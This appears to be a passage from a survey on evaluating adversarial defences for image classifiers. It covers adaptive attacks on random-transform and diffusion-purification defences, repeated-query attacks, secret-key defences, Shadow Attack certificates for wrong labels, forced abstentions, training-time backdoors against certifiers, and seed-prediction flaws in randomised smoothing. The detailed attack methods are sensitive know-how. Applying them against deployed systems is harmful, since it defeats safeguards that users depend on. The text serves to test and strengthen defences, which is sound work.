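Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT, 2019) changes each image with a random selection of transforms, such as swirling, zooming, added noise and JPEG compression, applied in random order. Its designers claimed that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defences. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they had tested it with an adaptive attack, which combined BPDA with averaging over the random choices.

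Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The original attack used gradients from small networks, each trained to imitate one transformation. Many of the transformations have exact gradients, however, so an attacker needs imitations only for the rest.

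| Gradients used by the attacker | Accuracy, full set of transformations | Accuracy, only transformations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned imitations, as in the original test | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Pretend that every transformation does nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The imitations were worse than doing nothing. Each pixel in an imitation's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moved parts of the 224-pixel-wide image further than that. The imitations were also trained on unmodified images, but during an attack they received images that other transformations had already changed, and one bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain of transformations.

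BaRT's designers could not release their code or model, so these figures are for a reconstruction. Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own version from transformations with exact gradients and tuned it for robustness, to give this type of defence its best chance. The last row shows an ordinary network trained adversarially, without randomness.

| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned defence, no attack | 89.04% | 81.12% |
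| Tuned defence, AutoAttack | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Tuned defence, PGD with averaged losses | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Tuned defence, new attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 37.10% | 45.30% |

The attack that left accuracy at 70.79% already sampled the defence's own transformations and had exact gradients for all of them, so it could fairly be called adaptive. But its gradient estimates varied too much from one sample to the next to be reliable. The new attack averages the network's raw scores before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and builds up momentum over many steps. Accuracy fell to 23% with the new momentum method alone, and to 51% with the other two changes but no momentum. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, compared with the ten or so that usually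 suffice against a deterministic network.

AutoAttack did worst because it was built for deterministic models and usually stops at the first wrong answer, which a randomised defence may give by chance. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 77.34% accuracy on Imagenette when one wrong answer during the attack counted as a success, and 85.46% when they classified the finished images again with fresh transformations.

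### Purifying images with a diffusion model

DiffPure, a defence from 2022, cleans up inputs with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The defence adds noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

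The gradient for such a defence must pass back through dozens of runs of a large network, and storing the intermediate results takes more memory than most testers have. DiffPure saved memory with the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver and can give inaccurate gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could compute its gradient directly. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, PGD averaged over the noise left DiffPure with 74.38% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.84% when it used the shorter process. A similar defence, GDMP, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

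*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) illustrates why BPDA fails here. BPDA usually treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. That is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but a diffusion model makes large, structured changes even to clean images.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (*DiffBreak*, 2024, revised 2026) computed the full gradient by saving the intermediate images and recalculating each step when needed. They found errors in all earlier implementations of this method. In some, rounding probably made the diffusion model run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. The table compares results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

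| Attack and how the tester counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA (Lee and Kim) | 81.45% |
| PGD through the shorter process (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% |
| Corrected gradients, one purification | 48.05% |
| Corrected gradients, any error in 20 purifications of the final image | 30.86% |
| Corrected gradients, any error in 10 purifications at any step of the attack | 17.19% |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
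| Low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 purifications | 3.13% |

The figures for a single purification agree well. *ADBM* (2024), which also used full gradients, found 45.83%. With 256 to 512 test images, differences of two or three points could be sampling error.

The 17.19% comes from a test in which Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first error, so one image could have had as many as 1,000 chances to fail. An attacker who can submit a finished image only ten times would succeed less often. The 30.86% is closer to what a real attacker could expect from resubmitting an image, though it comes from a smaller network and a shorter attack.

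Majority voting helps the defender. The lowest accuracy for the ten-copy vote at this attack size was 38.28%, which Kassis and colleagues reached with a method from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues argue that averaging the gradient over all purifications misleads the attacker, who should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. With correct gradients, their method succeeded on only three more images out of 256 than the standard attack on DiffPure. On GDMP it did worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy instead of 16.80%. Most of the improvement over earlier attacks therefore seems to come from fixing the gradients.

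The low-frequency attack has a different threat model. It spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not hide well, and limits them with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. So the 3.13% doesn't refute a claim of robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, but it suggests that such robustness gives little protection in practice. *TARO* (2026) ran the same kind of attack on two standard diffusion purifiers and found 0.0% accuracy for both. It also reports that its own purifier holds up substantially better, but the other results in this section are a good reason to wait for an independent test.

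MimicDiffusion shows how an attack with missing gradients can make a defence look robust. The defence generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide generation. An attacker's gradient can therefore reach the input only through the guidance, and computing it requires second derivatives that standard software omits by default. The defence's originally reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients, accuracy was 25.78%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies.

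### An attacker who tries again

If an attacked image fools a randomised classifier 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

The attacker may not need to alter the image. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including a randomised generative classifier that misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time when the same image was submitted repeatedly. At 10%, an attacker who submits an image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one misclassification. Averaging over more random samples could reduce these errors, but the defence would take longer to classify each image.

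Lucas and colleagues found the same effect in randomised smoothing. They submitted unaltered CIFAR-10 images repeatedly and counted an image as misclassified after one wrong answer. The accuracy of the ordinary version fell with each further attempt, even when each answer was a majority vote over 100 noisy copies, while a version that reused the same noise for every query kept its accuracy. They always took the majority answer, without the usual option to abstain, which would have turned some of these errors into refusals.

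A tester cannot determine from average accuracy over single attempts how much retrying will help. If the average is 95%, every image could have a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, and accuracy would fall to 36% after 20 attempts. Or 5% of the images could always fail and the rest never fail, and accuracy would stay at 95%. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to submit each finished image many times.

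*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues for the opposite standard, in which an attack counts as successful only if it changes the average prediction over many random draws. That is fair if the deployed system averages over that many draws. But DiffPure normally purifies an image once and classifies the result, so an attacker needs to succeed on only one draw.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the service. A login system can lock an account after ten failures, but a spammer can keep sending the same message. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) propose storing hashed fingerprints of past queries and rejecting new queries that are too similar, whichever account they come from. In their own tests, this detected most query-based attacks, which build an adversarial image through repeated queries, within the first two to six queries. It would also catch exact repeats, at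 least until the defender clears the stored fingerprints, which Li and colleagues suggest doing every day or two. It cannot stop an attacker who prepares the image offline and succeeds on the first attempt.

### Why noise flatters the defence

Randomness makes a defence easier to beat by retrying, but it also makes the defence harder to test, because an attack that averages over too few random draws is weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that purifiers that add and remove only a little noise are more vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute. Longer purification may therefore appear more robust partly because it is harder to attack properly.

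Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version of the defence by resetting the random seed before each prediction. They compared deterministic and original versions of three defences on CIFAR-10. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote used about five noisy copies, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining many predictions rather than from unpredictable noise. For a defence based on an energy model, which nudges noisy inputs towards more typical images, the two versions were almost equally robust.

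DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 67% when the noise was always the same, 83% when the defence alternated between two noise patterns, and 88% with three patterns, the same as for the original defence. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. But they used AutoAttack's version of PGD, while Lee and Kim reduced the original defence's accuracy to 47%. If the attack was too weak to break DiffPure with either fixed or random noise, we cannot learn much from the comparison about where the robustness comes from.

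*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It gives the attacker the exact random values and finds that diffusion purifiers depend on randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove adversarial changes. If so, DiffPure's remaining accuracy of 46% to 48% under a single attempt depends heavily on the attacker not knowing the noise, and the obvious way around that is to retry. Either way, testing with fixed noise is useful because it rules out unknown noise as the reason an attack is weak, and any drop in accuracy shows how much the defence relies on unpredictability.

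### Secret keys

Some defences draw their randomness once and keep it secret. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposed hiding a keyed first layer while leaving the rest of the model open to the attacker, and claimed that approximating the hidden layer would be nearly impossible. The 2020 honeypot defence shows why such claims need testing.

The honeypot defence trains a backdoor into its own network. Ordinary attacks tend to use this backdoor because it is an easy way to get a wrong label, and the network's internal activations then resemble a secret signature. The detector rejects inputs that match the signature too closely. Its AUC is the chance that it scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The defence's designers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks,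 which could make changes 6.3 times as large.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the detector's AUC to 0.02 within the original limit, after two and a half hours of work. His first attempt used the same formula as the designers' own adaptive attack, a weighted sum of one term for fooling the classifier and another for evading the detector. It reduced the AUC to 0.46, and he could not explain why theirs had failed. He reached 0.02 by alternating between the two goals, working on the detector whenever the classifier was already wrong.

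Those attacks used the signature, but Carlini found that an attacker could succeed without being given it. The defence draws ordinary attacks towards the signature, so the attacker can estimate it by running ordinary attacks on many images and averaging the resulting activations. Carlini reports that this also broke the defence, but gives no separate AUC. The designers added more randomness and more layers in the published version, which he did not test.

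Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, use a secret that an attacker could not recover in this way. Their detector rounds each pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime, and a secret bit for each pixel decides the direction. With two decimal places, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41, because 37 and 41 are the primes on either side of 38. The detector then compares the rounded image's closest neighbours with the image's closest neighbours in a network's internal features, and treats a mismatch as a sign of attack. Kaul and colleagues prove bounds on the detector's error rates under statistical assumptions. These bounds are weaker than a certificate for each input, but the paper reports strong results against adaptive attackers.

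An attacker who knows everything except the secret bits can draw many sets of bits at random and look for a change that evades the detector on average. The attacker doesn't need to guess which of the 2³⁰⁷² possible sets was used for a CIFAR-10 image if most sets give similar results. At four decimal places, the resolution that Kaul and colleagues use for some of their calculations, neighbouring primes are never more than 36 apart, so the bits change a pixel by at most 0.0036, which is less than one of its 255 steps. An attack that works for random bits would probably work for the real ones. At two decimal places the bits can change a pixel by about 20 steps, so hiding them should make more difference, though the rounding also destroys more of the image.

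Encryption makes it much harder for an attacker to average over possible keys. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can approximate secret preprocessing if the defender chooses it from a small set of common options. It proposes encrypting each 16-byte block of a file with the AES cipher before passing the file to the classifier. The same file encrypted under a different key gives the classifier a completely different input, so an attack on one key should reveal little about another. However, the classifier has to be trained on files encrypted with its own key, so replacing a leaked key would mean retraining it.

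A secret key should usually be easy to replace and impossible to discover through queries. Kaul and colleagues' bits come close to meeting both conditions if the defender runs the model on its own servers, since changing them should require only rounding the reference images again and refitting a small classifier. Secrecy is not a fair assumption for software that runs on customers' computers, because an attacker can buy a copy and extract the key. It is also not a fair assumption for the honeypot's signature, which is built into the network's weights and shows up in the results of ordinary attacks.

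Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers might withstand stronger attacks if they used private random dynamics. Such a purifier would also have a secret key. To test it, an attacker could draw other keys from the same distribution, build the attack against those, and measure how often the attack works on a key not used to build it.

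## Certified wrong answers and forced abstentions

An attacker who cannot break a certificate can still exploit a system that relies on it. The attacker may obtain a certificate for a wrong answer, or make the system abstain by preventing it from certifying a right one.

A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to all inputs within a certain distance, but not that the label is correct or that nobody has altered the input. If an attacker alters a photograph of a swan so that it lies well inside the region the classifier labels "hook", the surrounding images are labelled "hook" too, and the wrong label has a valid certificate.

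Suppose the original image has a certified radius of r₁ and the altered image has a different label with a certified radius of r₂. The two certified regions cannot overlap, so the images must be at least r₁ + r₂ apart. An attacker who wants a strong certificate for a wrong label therefore has to make a large change, and the hard part is making one that people won't notice.

### The Shadow Attack

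Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, do this with changes that look like soft shadows. The Certification Aware Attack of Cullen and colleagues looks for the smallest change that works, but the Shadow Attack makes large changes on purpose. For an image x and a wrong label z, it looks for the change δ that maximises

−L(x + δ, z) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ),

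where the λs are weights that the attacker chooses. The four terms work as follows:

- L is the classifier's loss for the wrong label. It is low when the classifier confidently labels the altered image z.
- C penalises the average size of the change in each colour channel, which stops the whole image from becoming much darker or changing colour.
- TV, for total variation, penalises differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, which keeps δ smooth.
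- Dissim penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue, so that pixels become lighter or darker but keep their hue. A stricter version of the attack uses one grey pattern for all three channels, which makes this term zero.

TV alone would not be enough, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves it at zero.

The ℓ2 distance measures the size of a change, regardless of its pattern. Darkening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10 of its 255 steps makes the photograph slightly dimmer, a change of length 2.17. Randomly adding or subtracting 10 steps at each value gives a change of the same length, but it looks like grain. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 1.9, so none of its certificates could cover even the slight dimming.

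To attack a smoothed classifier, Ghiasi and colleagues average the loss L over 400 noisy copies of the altered image. The attack pulls the copies towards a particular wrong label, so the copies that don't yet get that label count most in the average. Averaging the losses works badly when the attacker is only pushing copies away from the correct label. Here, the attack keeps improving until nearly all the copies get the wrong label, which raises that label's share of the vote and with it the certified radius.

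The attack does this for every wrong label and keeps the best result. With nine wrong labels, 300 steps and 400 copies, it takes about a million gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image, although Ghiasi and colleagues found that ten steps were enough. On images where the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack with separate colour channels always succeeded, and the grey version succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares average certified radii.

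| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average. This is true for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii were almost 40% smaller at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for ImageNet, so a full search might find stronger certificates.

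A defender cannot solve the problem by accepting only images with large certified radii. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.47 would reject roughly half of the natural images and let most of the attacked ones through. Training on attacked images did not help much either. For the networks that Salman and colleagues trained this way, the average radius was 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones.

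The attack also works on CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks to have tight interval bounds on their outputs when each pixel value varies by up to ε. The attacker looks for an image whose whole output range favours the wrong label. The next table gives averages over several CIFAR-10 networks.

| ε | Networks | Natural images correct and certified | Attacked images wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
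| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

At ε = 8/255, attacked images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received certificates for correct ones. The figures for 2/255 are doubtful, because the paper's text gives the attack a success rate of roughly 15% there. When Ghiasi and colleagues aimed only for a wrong label and ignored the bounds, the share of failed attacks rose by about half. At 8/255, that increase would leave almost no certified wrong answers. The attacker therefore has to target the certificate as well as the label.

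The changes are larger than the certified radius, so they fall outside the threat model and don't refute any proof. Ghiasi and colleagues state that the certificates remain technically correct. But the attack does show that a large certified radius is weak evidence that a label is right when attackers are free to make larger changes. It is less clear how often people would notice those changes, because the paper includes example images but no tests with human observers.

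### Changing the measure of distance

An attacker can also leave a certified region by making a change that is small in a different measure of distance. If each of an image's d values may change by up to ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore covers all such changes only up to

ε = r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all of them can change, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 0.009 per value (0.5/√3072), or 2.3 of the 255 steps.

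In the other direction, an ℓ2 change can fall entirely on a single value, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε. The table gives both conversions, with ImageNet images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

| Certificate | Guarantee in the other measure, CIFAR-10 | Guarantee in the other measure, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 per value | 0.33/255 per value |
| ℓ2 radius of 1.0 | 4.6/255 per value | 0.66/255 per value |
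| ℓ2 radius of 3.0 | 13.8/255 per value | 2.0/255 per value |
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | ℓ2 radius of 0.031 | ℓ2 radius of 0.031 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is too small to cover a change of even 1/255 in every pixel value, which has an ℓ2 length of 1.52. Many attack papers use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. To cover that limit on CIFAR-10, a smoothed classifier would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, where the best certified accuracy of Salman and colleagues was between 18% and 29%. On ImageNet it would need a radius of 12.2, but the noisiest classifier of Cohen and colleagues could certify a radius of at most about 3.8.

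A network may be more robust than these guarantees imply, but designing the noise for another distance does not remove the problem. The ℓp distances include ℓ2 and approach ℓ∞ as p grows. *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) cites a result that, for p above 2, the largest radius smoothing can certify shrinks with the dimension d as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For very large p this is close to 1/√d, the same loss as in the conversion.

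Another approach is to certify robustness to the specific change one is worried about. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet against rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A rotation can be described by a single angle, so a proof can cover every angle in a range. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, doubt that anyone could write such a description for every change that leaves an image looking the same. A second network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

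### Forcing a refusal

Defenders usually measure certified accuracy on a test set before deployment. Some systems also try to certify each input they receive. They answer if they can certify that the label is constant within ε, and abstain otherwise. If an input is certified and the attacker has changed it by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified region and so gets the same label. Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for this and favour networks with a known limit on how fast the output can change with the input (a Lipschitz bound), because certifying an input then takes little more than a division.

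When a system checks each input at run time and refuses to answer if the check fails, an attacker can try to force a refusal. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε = 0.5, and the nearest image with a different label is 0.8 away from the original input. No permitted attack can change the label, and the system would normally answer. But if the attacker moves the input 0.4 towards that other image, the remaining distance is only 0.4. This is less than ε, so the check fails and the system refuses to answer, even though its label is still right.

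Preventing forced abstentions for all changes up to ε requires robustness out to 2ε. Let x be the honest input and x′ the input after a change of at most ε. The system answers only if the label is constant within ε of x′. Every point in that region is within 2ε of x, so if the label is constant out to 2ε around x, the system answers wherever the attacker moves the input. If instead some point between ε and 2ε from x has a different label, the attacker can move x by ε straight towards it. That point is then at most ε from x′, so the system abstains.

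With randomised smoothing, a shift of length s can reduce an input's certified radius by at most s. If we ignore sampling error, the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report on ImageNet therefore give a rough idea of the loss in certified accuracy.

| Run-time check at ε | Correct answers without an attack | Correct answers guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 19% |

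The two figures in a row may come from classifiers with different σ, so the drops are only approximate. An attacker may also be unable to cause the full drop, because the actual network may not have the worst-case direction that the proof allows for.

Without the run-time check, at least 49% of images would still get correct answers under attacks of up to 0.5, because the certificate on the original image guarantees the answer with or without the check. With the check, the system refuses inputs whose labels might have changed, but loses some of those correct answers.

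In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) demonstrated such attacks on state-of-the-art certified defences. They argue that every defence that checks local robustness at run time is too cautious in this way, even if its check is exact. An exact check avoids refusals caused by a loose proof, but it would still refuse in the example above, because the nearby image with a different label exists. In *Research Statement*, Mangal calls the resulting loss of usefulness drastic.

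The requirement also doubles how far apart the classes must be. Mangal and colleagues assume that honest inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, which allows a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε. To rule out forced refusals as well, each honest input needs a region of radius 2ε to itself, so inputs with different labels must be at least 4ε apart. A dataset can meet the first condition but not the second, in which case no training can prevent all forced refusals.

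A cascade of several networks can reduce refusals by returning the answer of the first network that certifies its own prediction. But Mangal reports that a cascade can return certified answers that are wrong even within the threat model. Suppose the first network labels an input "dog" but cannot certify it, and the second certifies "cat". After a small change to the input, the first network may be able to certify "dog". Each network's certificate is valid, but the cascade's answer has changed from "cat" to "dog" within the supposedly certified distance. A tester should therefore check that a certificate covers the whole system, not just the network that gave the answer.

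### Planting a refusal during training

An attacker with access to training can cause refusals on a much larger scale. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, plant a backdoor that makes the certifier fail whenever the input carries a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, though the label may stay correct. The attacker either trains the model and supplies it to the victim (the direct attack) or only adds poisoned examples to the data the victim trains on (the indirect attack).

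Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. The experiments covered several datasets, several network designs and several certifiers that compute bounds through the network. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted existing backdoor defences, but these had little or no effect.

Certified accuracy measured before deployment does not reveal this attack, because the test images do not carry the trigger. Run-time checks detect the problem, but the system must then fall back on something else, often a slower method or a person. Suppose a certifier normally passes 97% of inputs and a person handles the rest. A drop of 95 points would leave it passing 2% of inputs with the trigger, and the person would have to handle 98% of those inputs instead of 3%. If there is no time for that, the operator must either leave the inputs unanswered or accept answers without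 a guarantee.

### Fitting a model to a known certification set

Certification is slow, so defenders often certify only a small sample of inputs, and an attacker who supplies the model can tailor it to that sample. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues study this problem in federated learning in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021). Five of 500 clients take part in each round, and the server combines their updates by taking the median. The median fails if at least three of the five are malicious, which will eventually happen when 175 of the 500 clients are malicious. The attackers can then replace the shared model with one that only looks robust.

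The table compares three MNIST models. The second was made with defensive distillation, which trains a network to give outputs so extreme that standard attacks get no usable gradient. An attacker who knows this can rescale the outputs, recover the gradient and fool the network. The third model has a backdoor whose trigger stays within the attack limit.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD (ℓ∞ limit 0.25) | Certified accuracy (ℓ∞ limit 0.1) |
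|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adversarial training | 98.8% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Distilled | 97.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Backdoored | 98.8% | 94.1% | 0% |

Both compromised models did better than the honest one under a standard attack, and only certification exposed them. But at a limit of 0.25, even the honest model had a certified accuracy of zero. Zizzo and colleagues therefore also measure the average amount by which the proof falls short, which they call the certifiable loss. The server rejects an update if this loss changes by more than 10%, or if any of its accuracy measures falls below 90% of its value in the previous round.

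An adaptive attacker who knows the certification images can train the distilled model further until it produces the expected figures on those images. The resulting certificates are genuine, but the model may still be weak on other images. On MNIST, when the server checked only certified accuracy at 0.1, the model passed but remained vulnerable to larger attacks, such as those at 0.25.

When the server also checked the certifiable loss at 0.25, the attack worked only with small certification sets. The server used 1,000 images, and the attack had found no solution after 72 hours with just 500. Certifying more images also made the attacker's model more robust on images outside the set, which defeats the purpose of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model, although Zizzo and colleagues think that a larger network might have enough capacity for both objectives.

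These results are encouraging for the defender, but they depend on one attack method and limited computation. A precaution that takes less work is to certify images that the attacker could not have known when preparing the model. For 1,000 randomly chosen images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured certified accuracy within 4.3 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that nobody fitted the model to those images, which a fixed, public set cannot ensure.

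### Do certificates provide security?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than actual security. They worry particularly about users who do not follow the technical details and so feel safer than they are. They accept the mathematics but say existing research does not support using certified defences in practice.

Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier. They argue mainly that it ends the cycle of publishing, breaking and repairing defences, because no attack within the stated distance can push accuracy below the certified figure. This assumes that changes within that distance never alter an image's correct label. They also grant that certified defences are not widely used and that the practical effect of the research is unclear.

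The evidence supports their argument within those limits. Adaptive attacks reduced many uncertified defences to almost zero accuracy, while the Shadow Attack and the Certification Aware Attack left the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers unchanged. But the cycle can continue outside those limits, because certification covers only one set of attacks and attackers can use others. The Shadow Attack went outside the limits and succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 image tested.

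Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement, since an attacker who can make larger changes can make small ones too. This is a good reason to want robustness to small changes but a weaker one to want certificates, because an ordinary attack can show that a model falls short of the minimum. A certificate is needed to show that the model meets it, which matters most when a failure would be serious and the limit on the attacker is realistic.

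Their theorem about run-time checks illustrates what worries Cullen, Montague and colleagues. It states that if the system answers, the input "is not an adversarial example". This is correct because the paper defines adversarial examples as changes of at most ε. A Shadow Attack image can pass the same check with a wrong label, and an operator who sees only the word "certified" could not know that the guarantee excludes it. An accurate message would be that no change smaller than ε, in the stated distance, could have produced this label from an input with a different label.

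## Sampling, random numbers and arithmetic beneath the proof

The proof behind a certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but a program computes the certificate. For a smoothed classifier, the program estimates vote shares from a sample of noisy copies of the input, draws the noise from a random number generator, and rounds almost every number it computes. The certificate's error rate accounts for the sampling, but the proof does not account for rounding or a bad generator. An attacker who knows the program can search for inputs where its output differs from what exact mathematics would give.

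### From votes to a radius

The certified radius depends on pA, the true share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The program has only a sample, in which k of n copies got that label. Cohen and colleagues convert this count into a lower bound on pA with the Clopper–Pearson method (1934). The bound is the value of pA at which a count of k or more would occur with probability α, the accepted error rate. The method rejects smaller values because they would make a count that high even less likely.

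If all n copies agree, the probability of that result is pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n) and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives radii for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

If the true share is 99%, the radius formula gives 2.33σ, and the radius certified from 100,000 copies is close to that. If the copies are unanimous, the certified radius keeps growing with n, but so slowly that reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies.

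The bound is valid only if the program chooses the winning label from one set of copies and estimates that label's share of the votes from another. If two labels each had exactly half of the votes and the program used the same copies for both steps, either label could lead by chance, and the error rate would double.

The theorem also requires the base classifier's answers to be independent of earlier inputs and answers, as Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. A classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards could get a large certificate and then violate it. A tester should therefore be wary of systems that adapt to recent queries.

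### What the error rate covers

The error rate applies to one run of the certification procedure, so false certificates can add up over a test set. To be 99.9% confident that none of 10,000 images has a false certificate, the defender can divide α = 0.001 by 10,000. When all 100,000 copies of an image receive the same label, this reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

An attacker may be able to certify the same input repeatedly and keep the largest radius. After 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one radius is too large can be as high as 63%. The excess will usually be small if the program uses many copies. For example, a label with exactly half of the votes should get no certificate. The largest radius it gets in a million runs would typically be below 0.01σ with 100,000 copies per run, and about 0.2σ with 100 copies.

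Repeated queries are a bigger problem for the answers themselves. A live service may use only 1,000 noisy copies of the input per answer. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues has its own error rate, α, which limits the chance that it returns a different label from the ideal classifier. If an attacker moves an input close to the edge of its certified region, the service will nearly always abstain, but with α = 0.001 it may return the wrong label about once in 2,000 attempts, even though the certificate is valid.

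To remedy forced abstentions, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead. This also helps here. Guaranteeing that label 60% of the votes instead of 50% shortens the radius by about 0.25σ. Within that radius, a service that uses 1,000 copies would abstain on only about 0.1% of attempts and would almost never return the wrong label.

### When the attacker knows the seed

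Most programs get their noise from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so an attacker who knows the seed can predict the noise and choose an input based on it. Smoothing's guarantee requires noise that is independent of the input, so it does not cover this attacker.

Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the service uses three copies with known noise values of −0.3, 0.2 and 1.1. The base classifier answers "dog" within 0.01 of 1.7 and within 0.01 of 2.2, and "cat" everywhere else. With fresh noise, each copy has at most a 1.6% chance of landing in the "dog" intervals, so "cat" has a radius of at least 2.1 at every input. But at an input of 2, the copies with known noise land at 1.7, 2.2 and 3.1, and "dog" wins by two votes to one.

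Real defences use more copies than this example, which also places the gaps to suit the noise. However, an attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and needs only about 51 votes if the service uses 100 copies. Lucas and colleagues' comparison of fixed and fresh noise suggests that a fixed seed may be hard to exploit in practice, but it measures accuracy under one attack and cannot restore the guarantee.

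A dishonest model supplier who knows the seed and the test images could train the base classifier on the exact noisy copies that the certifier will use. The certifier should therefore choose the seed after receiving the model, and can record it so that others can repeat the run.

### When the attacker alters the generator

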